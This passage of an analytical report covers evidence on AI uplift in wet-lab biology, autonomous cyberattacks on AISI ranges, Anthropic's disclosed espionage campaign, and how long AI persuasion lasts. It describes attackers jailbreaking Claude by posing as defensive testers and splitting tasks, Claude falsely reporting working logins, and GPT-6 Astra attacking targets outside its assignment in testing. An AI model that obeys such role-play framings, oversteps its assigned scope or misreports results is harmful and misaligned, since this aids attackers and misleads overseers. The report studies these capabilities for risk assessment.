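where p₀ is the success rate without AI, p₁ the rate with it, and p̄ the average of the two. With p₀ at 6.6% and p₁ at 20%, n comes to 78, which is almost exactly the size of the groups. The trial therefore had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI tripled the success rate to about 20%. The exact test that the researchers used is stricter, and would need a rate nearer 22%.

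A trial would need far more people to detect a smaller effect, about 250 in each group for a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing, which would bring the rate to about 12%. Because five people in the internet group finished, at least 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant.

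The researchers had expected higher completion rates for the core tasks: 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results were known. Their median forecasts for the two groups, 12% and 27%, were also too high. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%.

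Although the trial had low power, it still provides evidence against a very large effect. The interval's upper limit is 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6% success rate, or about 17%, and a true success rate with AI much above that would be hard to reconcile with the result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion. The trial cannot distinguish a doubling from no effect, so it shouldn't reassure anyone who would worry about a doubling.

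### Why better answers did not produce more finished work

Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit and Hong and colleagues did not, partly because the two studies used different scoring. A test gives credit for each correct answer, while the laboratory trial's main outcome required success at all three difficult tasks. The models' age does not explain the difference, since both studies ran in 2025 and participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

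The results for individual tasks fit badly with the common explanation that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected beginners to find cell culture hard, because it depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. But more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was also the task in which AI seemed to help most. The explanation does have some support, since participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and a video can show how to handle cells in a way that a written answer can't.

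AI failed to help with cloning, and much of the trouble came before anyone touched a sample. For a November 2026 reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues went back to the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Sixty people in the group had requested materials for the task, and the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many of those 56 had requested several options that happened to include the right ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

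In the formula above, the chance of a sound plan was 29/60, or 48%, and the chance of carrying it out was 12/29, or 41%. Planning errors account for 31 of the group's failures and manual work for 17. Under the original count, the success rate at the manual stage would have been 12/56, about half as high. Some of those who planned badly would no doubt have failed at the manual stage too, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. Their analysis covers only the AI group, so it explains why so many of its members failed but doesn't show whether they planned better or worse than people who had only the internet.

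The way participants used AI may have contributed to the result. Two in five people in the AI group never sent a model a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment is often the quickest way to ask what went wrong. But within that group, neither heavier use nor sending more pictures predicted success in cell culture, so asking more questions would probably not have been enough.

Whether people can recognise a bad answer matters more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, describes mistakes of scale and yield figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them forward. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one pointed out that people may get this impression because they can't see errors outside their own field.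 A wrong answer is therefore more likely to spoil the work when the user is inexperienced, and a test that scores only the model measures its errors but not the user's ability to catch them.

### Newer models

Four leading models came out while the trial was running. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, describes the timing as a basic problem in a post published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A rigorous trial takes many weeks, but companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model.

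Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions better. As a rough estimate of how much this could matter, if all 60 people who requested cloning materials had used the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well in 2025 may also have been the more careful workers, and it covers only one of the three core tasks.

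Forecasters who knew the trial's results, but not the reanalysis, expected much less. Parry and colleagues report a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 500 people in each group to detect even the difference forecast for 2030. The forecasters also doubted that laboratory skill translates directly into danger. When they were asked to imagine a trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

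Companies and laboratories have since built written tests that are closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks that require an agent to interpret the messy raw data scientists see every day. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them what to do next. The agents generally interpreted past experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria.

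Given a one-sentence hint, the agent often showed that it had the necessary knowledge, which suggests that its weakness was in judging what mattered. This weakness makes it less useful to a novice, who would not know what hint to give. However, the scoring rewards agreement with what the laboratory decided, so an agent that proposed a different but equally sensible experiment could lose marks.

### Experts in the laboratory

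Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of experienced scientists doing laboratory work with and without AI. The tests that Anthropic listed for Mythos 5.1 included no hands-on trial. The closest was a planning exercise in which biologists and specialists in using AI worked together to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but every team had it, so the exercise did not measure how much the model helped.

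The AI-designed viruses show what experts can do with a model's output. According to Igiogbe, researchers at the Arc Institute used Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Their template was a well-studied phage that cannot infect people. The researchers then built the most promising designs, put them into bacteria and saw new viruses multiply. This showed that the new designs worked, which a written test cannot establish.

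But people chose the template, selected which designs to build and did all the laboratory work. The result is strong evidence about the model's output but little evidence about its autonomy. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much longer the same researchers would have needed with older methods.

Righetti expects trials of experts to be substantially harder to run than the trial of novices. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and work with possible harmful uses needs closer oversight. Such trials would measure how much AI helps experts, which the novice trial leaves open. A scientist who already has the manual skill would keep most of the benefit of a better plan, as in the invented example where the chance of success rose from 16% to 48%. The lack of a clear effect among novices therefore does not put an upper limit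 on how much AI could help experts.

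## How much of a cyberattack the model carries out itself

Growing a virus requires physical work in a laboratory, but most of a cyberattack happens on computers, where an AI agent with the right tools can do nearly everything a person can. A model could in principle run the whole attack, but the share it carries out varies a great deal, and calling an attack "autonomous" doesn't specify that share.

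### The parts of autonomy

How much of an attack a model carries out itself depends on who chooses the target, who supplies the access and tools, who makes the decisions along the way, who recovers when something fails, and who judges whether the attack worked. A model may do some of these things alone and rely on people for the rest.

People usually choose the target, but a model can add targets of its own, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports on AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra went after simulated software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions forbade internet access, it did so in 2 of 500.

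A model may not have to obtain its own access or tools. A tester may put it inside the network before the test starts, so it doesn't have to break in, and real attackers can often get tools ready-made. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, and that attackers are using agent software originally meant for testing a company's own defences. People, not models, wrote that software, but attackers can use it without having written it themselves, so the need for human-built tools is less reassuring than it sounds.

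The percentage of actions a model performs is most misleading as a guide to who made the decisions. Suppose that in an attack of 1,000 actions, a model performs 995 and a person performs five: picking the victim, approving the break-in, approving the use of stolen passwords, choosing which files to take and deciding when to stop. The model performed 99.5% of the actions, but the person made every choice that determined who got hurt and could have called off the attack at any of those points.

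The share of actions the model carries out matters because a person who makes only five decisions per attack can run many attacks at once. But that share is a poor guide to what would happen without the person. Counting the person's decisions isn't enough either, since someone who approves everything the model proposes isn't really deciding anything. A tester could measure the person's influence by removing them and seeing whether the attack goes differently.

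It is hard to rely on a model to judge whether it has succeeded when some of the successes it reports are false. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* describes early users' experiences of searching software for flaws with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At the security company Palo Alto Networks, about 30% of the models' findings were false positives, though the rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems. Users consistently got the best results by pairing the models with experienced researchers. However, Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product officer, pointed out that attackers already have that kind of expertise.

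### Why long chains are harder than single tasks

ExploitBench and similar tests set one task at a time. An attack on a network is a chain of tasks in which each step usually depends on the ones before. If a model succeeds at each of n steps with probability p, its chance of completing the chain is

P = p^n.

A model that succeeds at each step 97% of the time completes a 32-step chain 38% of the time, while a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes it 3% of the time. The two models would look fairly similar on single tasks, but the first is eleven times as likely to finish the chain.

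The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that the model cannot retry any of them. In a real attack, it often can retry. If the 90% model gets one more independent attempt at each step it fails, its reliability per step rises to 99% and its chance of finishing rises from 3% to 72%. Recovering from failures can therefore matter more than avoiding them, if the failures do not alert anyone. The steps may not be independent either. A model that lacks one essential skill will get stuck at the same step in every run, however reliable it is at the others.

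Models that score similarly on single tasks can differ widely on longer operations. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 94% on single network-attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra had 100%. On scenarios with many stages, where a model has to plan, adapt and recover from its own failures, Sol's rate fell to 27% and Astra's to 59%, widening the gap from 6 percentage points to 32. The scenarios are not simply the single tasks joined together, so these figures do not test the formula.

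AISI found a similar pattern in open-weight models. GLM-5.2, the strongest of them at the time of testing, came out in June 2026. On single tasks it did about as well as a leading closed model from four months earlier, but on longer attacks it only matched one from seven months earlier.

### How fast task length is growing

Researchers often summarise progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. They measure a task's length by how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a reliability of 80% and reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

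In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons in cyberattack were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months since late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Leaving out any one model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether their results marked the start of a faster trend.

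Other estimates of the doubling time are close. The firm Lyptus Research put it at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates 4.2 months for METR's tests of software engineering, a related but broader skill.

Lyptus also found that the best models it tested could do tasks of about three hours, but at 50% reliability, so that figure isn't comparable with AISI's. If a model were equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, the tasks it could do at 80% reliability would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, as long as those it could do at 50%, which is about one hour instead of three.

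The estimates are least certain at the high end. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI had no task long enough to show where the model would begin to fail. It did so even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. AISI accepts that this limit understates what models can do, but keeps it so that older and newer models can be compared.

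A longer time horizon also reflects only some parts of autonomy. Each of AISI's tasks is self-contained, with the target and access already provided. Longer tasks require the model to make more decisions and recover from more failures without help, but they don't test whether it could find a victim or get into the network.

### The three AISI ranges

AISI's cyber ranges test whole operations. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across all 10 runs, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

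A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, two equally capable models could easily differ by as much as the earlier and later versions did. But the later version was also the first model to finish another range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had failed on it, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

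The number of steps in a range is a poor measure of its difficulty. Under the formula above, the later version's results would imply a reliability of 98% per step on The Last Ones and 84% on Cooling Tower. The steps in Cooling Tower must have been much harder or involved more work.

AISI planted a weak route for models to find in both ranges, but not in Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 12, and an infrastructure fault cut short the other run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

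The models received only an objective, which was to gain administrator control of the research part of the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. This behaviour is strong evidence that the models could make decisions and recover from failures over a long attack, because no person was there to do it for them.

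The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is based on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even the slower figures are low for an attack on a hardened network. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 75% would do as well about 3% of the time.

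The ranges differ in what AISI supplied and what it left out.

| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs finished | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, later version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | Later version of Mythos Preview 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol none |
| Route to the goal | Planted | Planted | Not planted |
| Starting access | Already inside the network | Already inside the network | A connected machine without login details, plus extra access by mistake |
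| Defenders | None | None | Automated protection, but nobody watching or responding |
| Penalty for alarms | None | None | No team to act on an alarm |
| Model's safeguards | Not stated in AISI's summary | Not stated in AISI's summary | Off |

A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes their position as that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version of the range.

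Other omissions probably also made the range easier. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, including one that guards login secrets, and the models had to recover a login secret. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also smaller than most, with no cloud systems or real users, which could have helped the models by leaving them less to search or hindered them by leaving fewer ways in.

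The lack of defenders is the most important gap. If, for illustration, each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of alerting someone who could end the attack, a model would get through all of them unnoticed only 19% of the time. A model that otherwise finished in 6 of 10 runs would then finish in about 1 of 9. Nobody has established the true chance of detection. Irregular's results suggest that it may not be falling quickly, because Astra scored 52% on the evasion tests and Sol scored 51%, while Astra improved on Sol in everything else.

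AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in public use. So an ordinary customer who tried to use GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company could not expect the same outcome.

AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". They could improve with better software around the model, a larger budget or a human steering it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy supports AISI's assessment if a network that nobody is monitoring counts as hardened.

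### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Tests on a cyber range can show what a model can do unaided, but not how much real attackers leave to it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes, with high confidence, to a group working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

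Its best-known finding is that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The five parts of autonomy describe the campaign in more detail, and it differs from Zero Energy in nearly all of them.

| Part | Zero Energy | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | AISI | The attackers |
| Supplying access and tools | AISI supplied a connected machine; the models made some of their tools | The attackers built the software around Claude, mostly from common tools; Claude found ways in |
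| Making decisions | The models | Claude made the tactical ones; the attackers approved each major escalation |
| Recovering from failures | The models | Mostly Claude and the attackers' software, which could resume work after interruptions |
| Judging success | AISI, which had set a goal it could check | The attackers, who had to check what Claude reported |

The attackers decided when to move from looking at a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen logins to go further, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The attackers also had to persuade Claude to take part, by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

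How autonomous the campaign was depends on what is measured. Anthropic estimates the attackers' share at 10 to 20% of the total effort. In one example it gives, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes; in another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If Claude's longer times went with the person's longer times, people contributed roughly 3 to 5% of the working time in these examples, but they made all of the critical decisions. These times leave out the work of building the software. Once it is built, one person could supervise about two dozen of these operations in the time it takes to carry out one, which makes the arrangement appealing to attackers.

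Claude also claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, and presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the work at 80 to 90% from the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude. It could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so it could easily have missed work they did elsewhere, which would make the estimate too high. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

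Critics questioned the evidence, the novelty and the motive. Kevin Beaumont, a UK-based security researcher, said the techniques were all off the shelf. According to CyberScoop, he also complained that Anthropic had left little room for outside validation. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that intruders leave behind. According to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, investigators usually include these traces so that other defenders can check for the same attack.

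Others were harsher. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack reported that when the US senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun meant that AI companies were using fear to get rules that suited them.

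The objection that the tools weren't new is weakest against the claim of autonomy, because ordinary tools could be used by either a person or the model. Anthropic itself had written that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on common open source tools, and that having an AI combine them was new. Anthropic's commercial motive is a reason to check its figures, but doesn't show that they are wrong.

The missing evidence is a more serious problem, because without it nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the 80 to 90%. Anthropic wrote that it had shared information with the authorities and affected organisations, which may have helped them but doesn't answer the public criticism. Its edits the next day added a link and corrected the speed, but added no technical traces. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* found that experts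 still disagreed about how autonomous the operation had been. The campaign's existence and the general division of labour seem credible, but the percentage is best read as Anthropic's own estimate.

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes the campaign as significant but unusual, and the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 as more representative. In that breach, a single operator directed every stage and used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster.

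Even in the campaign Anthropic described, Claude may not have done the longest part of the work. Anthropic found signs that once the attackers had the information they wanted, they handed their continuing access to other teams.

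## Whether changed opinions, network access and running agents last

Attackers can hand over access to a network only if the access lasts until the next team starts using it. How long a result lasts is also a question for changed opinions and running agents. The evidence is by far the best for opinions, because researchers can ask the same people again months later.

### How researchers measure a change of opinion

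In a typical experiment, people rate how far they agree with a statement, talk to an AI system that is trying to change their view, and then rate the statement again. A control group talks about something unrelated. If the first group's average goes from 40 to 52 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the control group's goes from 40 to 42, the effect of the persuasion is 10 points. The other two points would have occurred without it, perhaps because people read the statement more carefully the second time or guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

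To measure persistence, researchers question both groups again weeks or months later and divide the later effect by the first. They should calculate both effects using only the people who came back. Otherwise, this ratio could change merely because the people easiest to persuade were more or less likely to return.

Studies also measure opinion change in different units. Some report the average shift on a scale, where 10 points may mean that everyone moved by 10 or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move. Others report how many more people answer yes to a yes-or-no question. The two kinds of result are not directly comparable, because someone who goes from strongly to mildly against a policy adds to the first but not the second.

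Stating an opinion costs nothing. Some researchers therefore also give people the chance to do something, such as donate money or sign a petition.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade others competitively or professionally. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and had 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants gave their view on one of ten UK policies and then had a text conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. A program randomly assigned them to an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which, or to a control conversation with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

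The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI beat professional canvassers from a UK fundraising company by 5.9 points. Among people who began opposed to the policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

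AI's lead depended on how much it could write. The models replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The claim that AI out-persuades experts is therefore well supported for text chat but may not hold on a doorstep or over the phone, where the speed of speech limits both sides.

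The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose company had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6p per person and the model increased them by 21.3p. The donations were real, but the most anyone could give was the £1 they had just received.

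Changing people's opinions may require different methods from changing their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults talked to an AI model, most of them about one of eight real petitions. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and an email address. Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

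The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight sets of instructions in the second. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. With so few combinations the estimates are rough, and the first is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.55. Even so, the results give no good reason to assume that a model which scores well on changing attitudes will be equally good at getting people to act.

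Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A model that gets a supporter to sign may therefore not have changed any opinion that could fade, and the signature stays on the petition whatever the signer thinks a month later.

### What remains after a month or more

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. For one model, GPT-4o, they followed up with participants a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments during election campaigns, reports that roughly a third of the effect remained after a month. The initial effect in those experiments was only 2 or 3 points on a 0–100 scale,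 so about 1 point remained.

The longest follow-up is of the people who had talked to AI models, debaters and canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues invited them all back in September 2026. About 70% of the participants in the policy experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), or 14% of the original.

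The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is 5% of the original. The interval for the remaining effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so the true share remaining could be anything from zero to about a quarter, and the result does not establish that AI's influence fades more slowly. AI was still more persuasive, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up.

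Participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave this time. Save the Children kept the money from the first round, so the conversations had a lasting result even though their influence on the donors had apparently worn off.

Other researchers use "lasting" for much shorter periods. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) bases the word on a two-week follow-up of about 45 people. The difference in effect between the persuasive and neutral chatbots was slightly larger after two weeks than immediately after the conversations, but in such a small sample that is more likely to be noise than real growth. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports effects that persisted for up to 21 days. The AI made people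 less confident of their political views when it argued against those views, but did not make them more confident when it argued in favour.

How long a changed opinion lasts also depends on what people hear next. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models that argued for the theory substantially raised belief in it, but later corrections reversed the increase. An effect that would otherwise have lasted for weeks may therefore disappear if someone answers the model's argument, which is more likely in an election campaign than after a survey.

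### How fast the effect decays

If an effect decays steadily, it loses the same fraction of its remaining size every day. The share left after t days is then

share = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the half-life, the time in which half the effect disappears. Rearranging gives h = t × ln 2 / ln(1/share). If 40% remains after 30 days, h is 30 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 23 days, and the effect shrinks by about 3% a day.

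| Study | What it measured | Delay | Share remaining | Half-life if decay is steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Views on political issues | 1 month | 36–42% | 20–24 days |
| *AI chatbots can persuade voters* | Support for a candidate | 1 month | About a third | 19 days |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Views on UK policies | 5–10 months | 14% | About 3.5 months |
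| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations | 4.5 months | None detected | Cannot be calculated |

Two measurements, one straight after the conversation and one at 30 days, cannot confirm that decay is steady, because the formula has a single unknown, h, and some value of h will always fit them. A third measurement can test whether it is. With a half-life of 23 days, about 1% of the effect would remain after five months and about 0.01% after ten. The September 2026 follow-up found 14%, and even the lower end of its interval is about 3%.

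The comparison is imperfect because the one-month results come from different people and mostly different issues, but it suggests that most of a change in opinion fades quickly and a small remainder fades slowly. For example, if 14% of the effect were permanent and the rest halved every 17 days, 40% would remain after 30 days and 14% after ten months. Many other curves would fit those numbers. A follow-up at three months would help to distinguish this mixed curve, which would leave 16% by then, from steady decay, which would leave 6%.

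For a decision with a fixed date, the timing of the conversation matters more than the shape of the curve. About 80% of the effect remains after a week on either curve, so a campaign that reached voters in the last few days before the vote would lose little of that effect to forgetting.

### From one conversation to a whole population

People who sign up for an experiment have agreed to pay attention. Outside one, a message has to reach people before it can persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take both steps into account. A simple estimate of the effect on a population's average opinion is

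change in the average = effect per person × share of people reached × share of the effect remaining.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show how much the effect per person depends on the kind of contact. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used the ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

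The gap is smaller, though still large, on the study's other scale. The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary) and the open conversation's effect was 0.36, so the open conversation was about 11 times as effective instead of 21. The covert effect is also hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect. Adjusting for people's earlier views would make the estimate more precise, but the true effect could still plausibly be zero, or two or three times the estimate.

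Suppose an open conversation with a 21-point effect reaches 2% of a population, and 40% of the effect remains after 30 days. Support across the population would then be 21 × 0.02 × 0.40, or about 0.17 points, higher. In an electorate of 10 million, 200,000 people would have the conversation. The number of them who support the policy would rise by 42,000 straight afterwards, and about 17,000 of that increase would remain a month later. If those 17,000 had all switched from opposing the policy to supporting it, the gap between the sides would change by twice as much, or 0.34 points. The calculation is only illustrative, because the 40% comes from studies of average ratings and the 21 points from a yes-or-no question.

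A reach of 2% may be optimistic for a campaign that contacts strangers. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), citing CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted responded to its chatbots. Of those who responded, 10 to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese article based on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to discuss politics with an AI. At that rate, the change in the example above would be about 0.08 points.

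In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting attention is harder than being persuasive. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. By that estimate, AI cuts the cost of persuasion by at most about half, far less than one might expect from the low cost of generating text.

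Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is sound for a campaign that has to find an audience, but weaker for a company whose popular chatbot already has one. An open conversation that reaches 2% of people moves average opinion by 0.42 points at first. Covert argument with a 1-point effect would move it by the same amount if it reached 42% of people. Only the operator of a very widely used chatbot, or someone who had gained control of it, could attempt that.

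The covert effect may have been so small because the policy seldom came up in eight weeks of ordinary use. If so, a topic that people discuss daily might produce a larger shift. Alternatively, covert arguments may be weak no matter how often people encounter them.

Repeated conversations could also sustain an effect. If every open conversation had the same immediate effect, and 40% of any effect remained after each month, the total effect of monthly conversations would approach 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …, or about 1.67 times the effect of one. It is uncertain whether people respond this way. They might tire of the arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a topic for future research.

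### Keeping a foothold in a network

A changed opinion usually fades on its own, but a company that discovers an intruder will try to remove them. In computer security, a foothold is access that an intruder can return to, and persistence means keeping that access when machines restart, passwords change or defenders clean the system. Breaking in does not guarantee either. An intruder may copy thousands of files and be locked out an hour later, or may do nothing for months and still be able to get back in.

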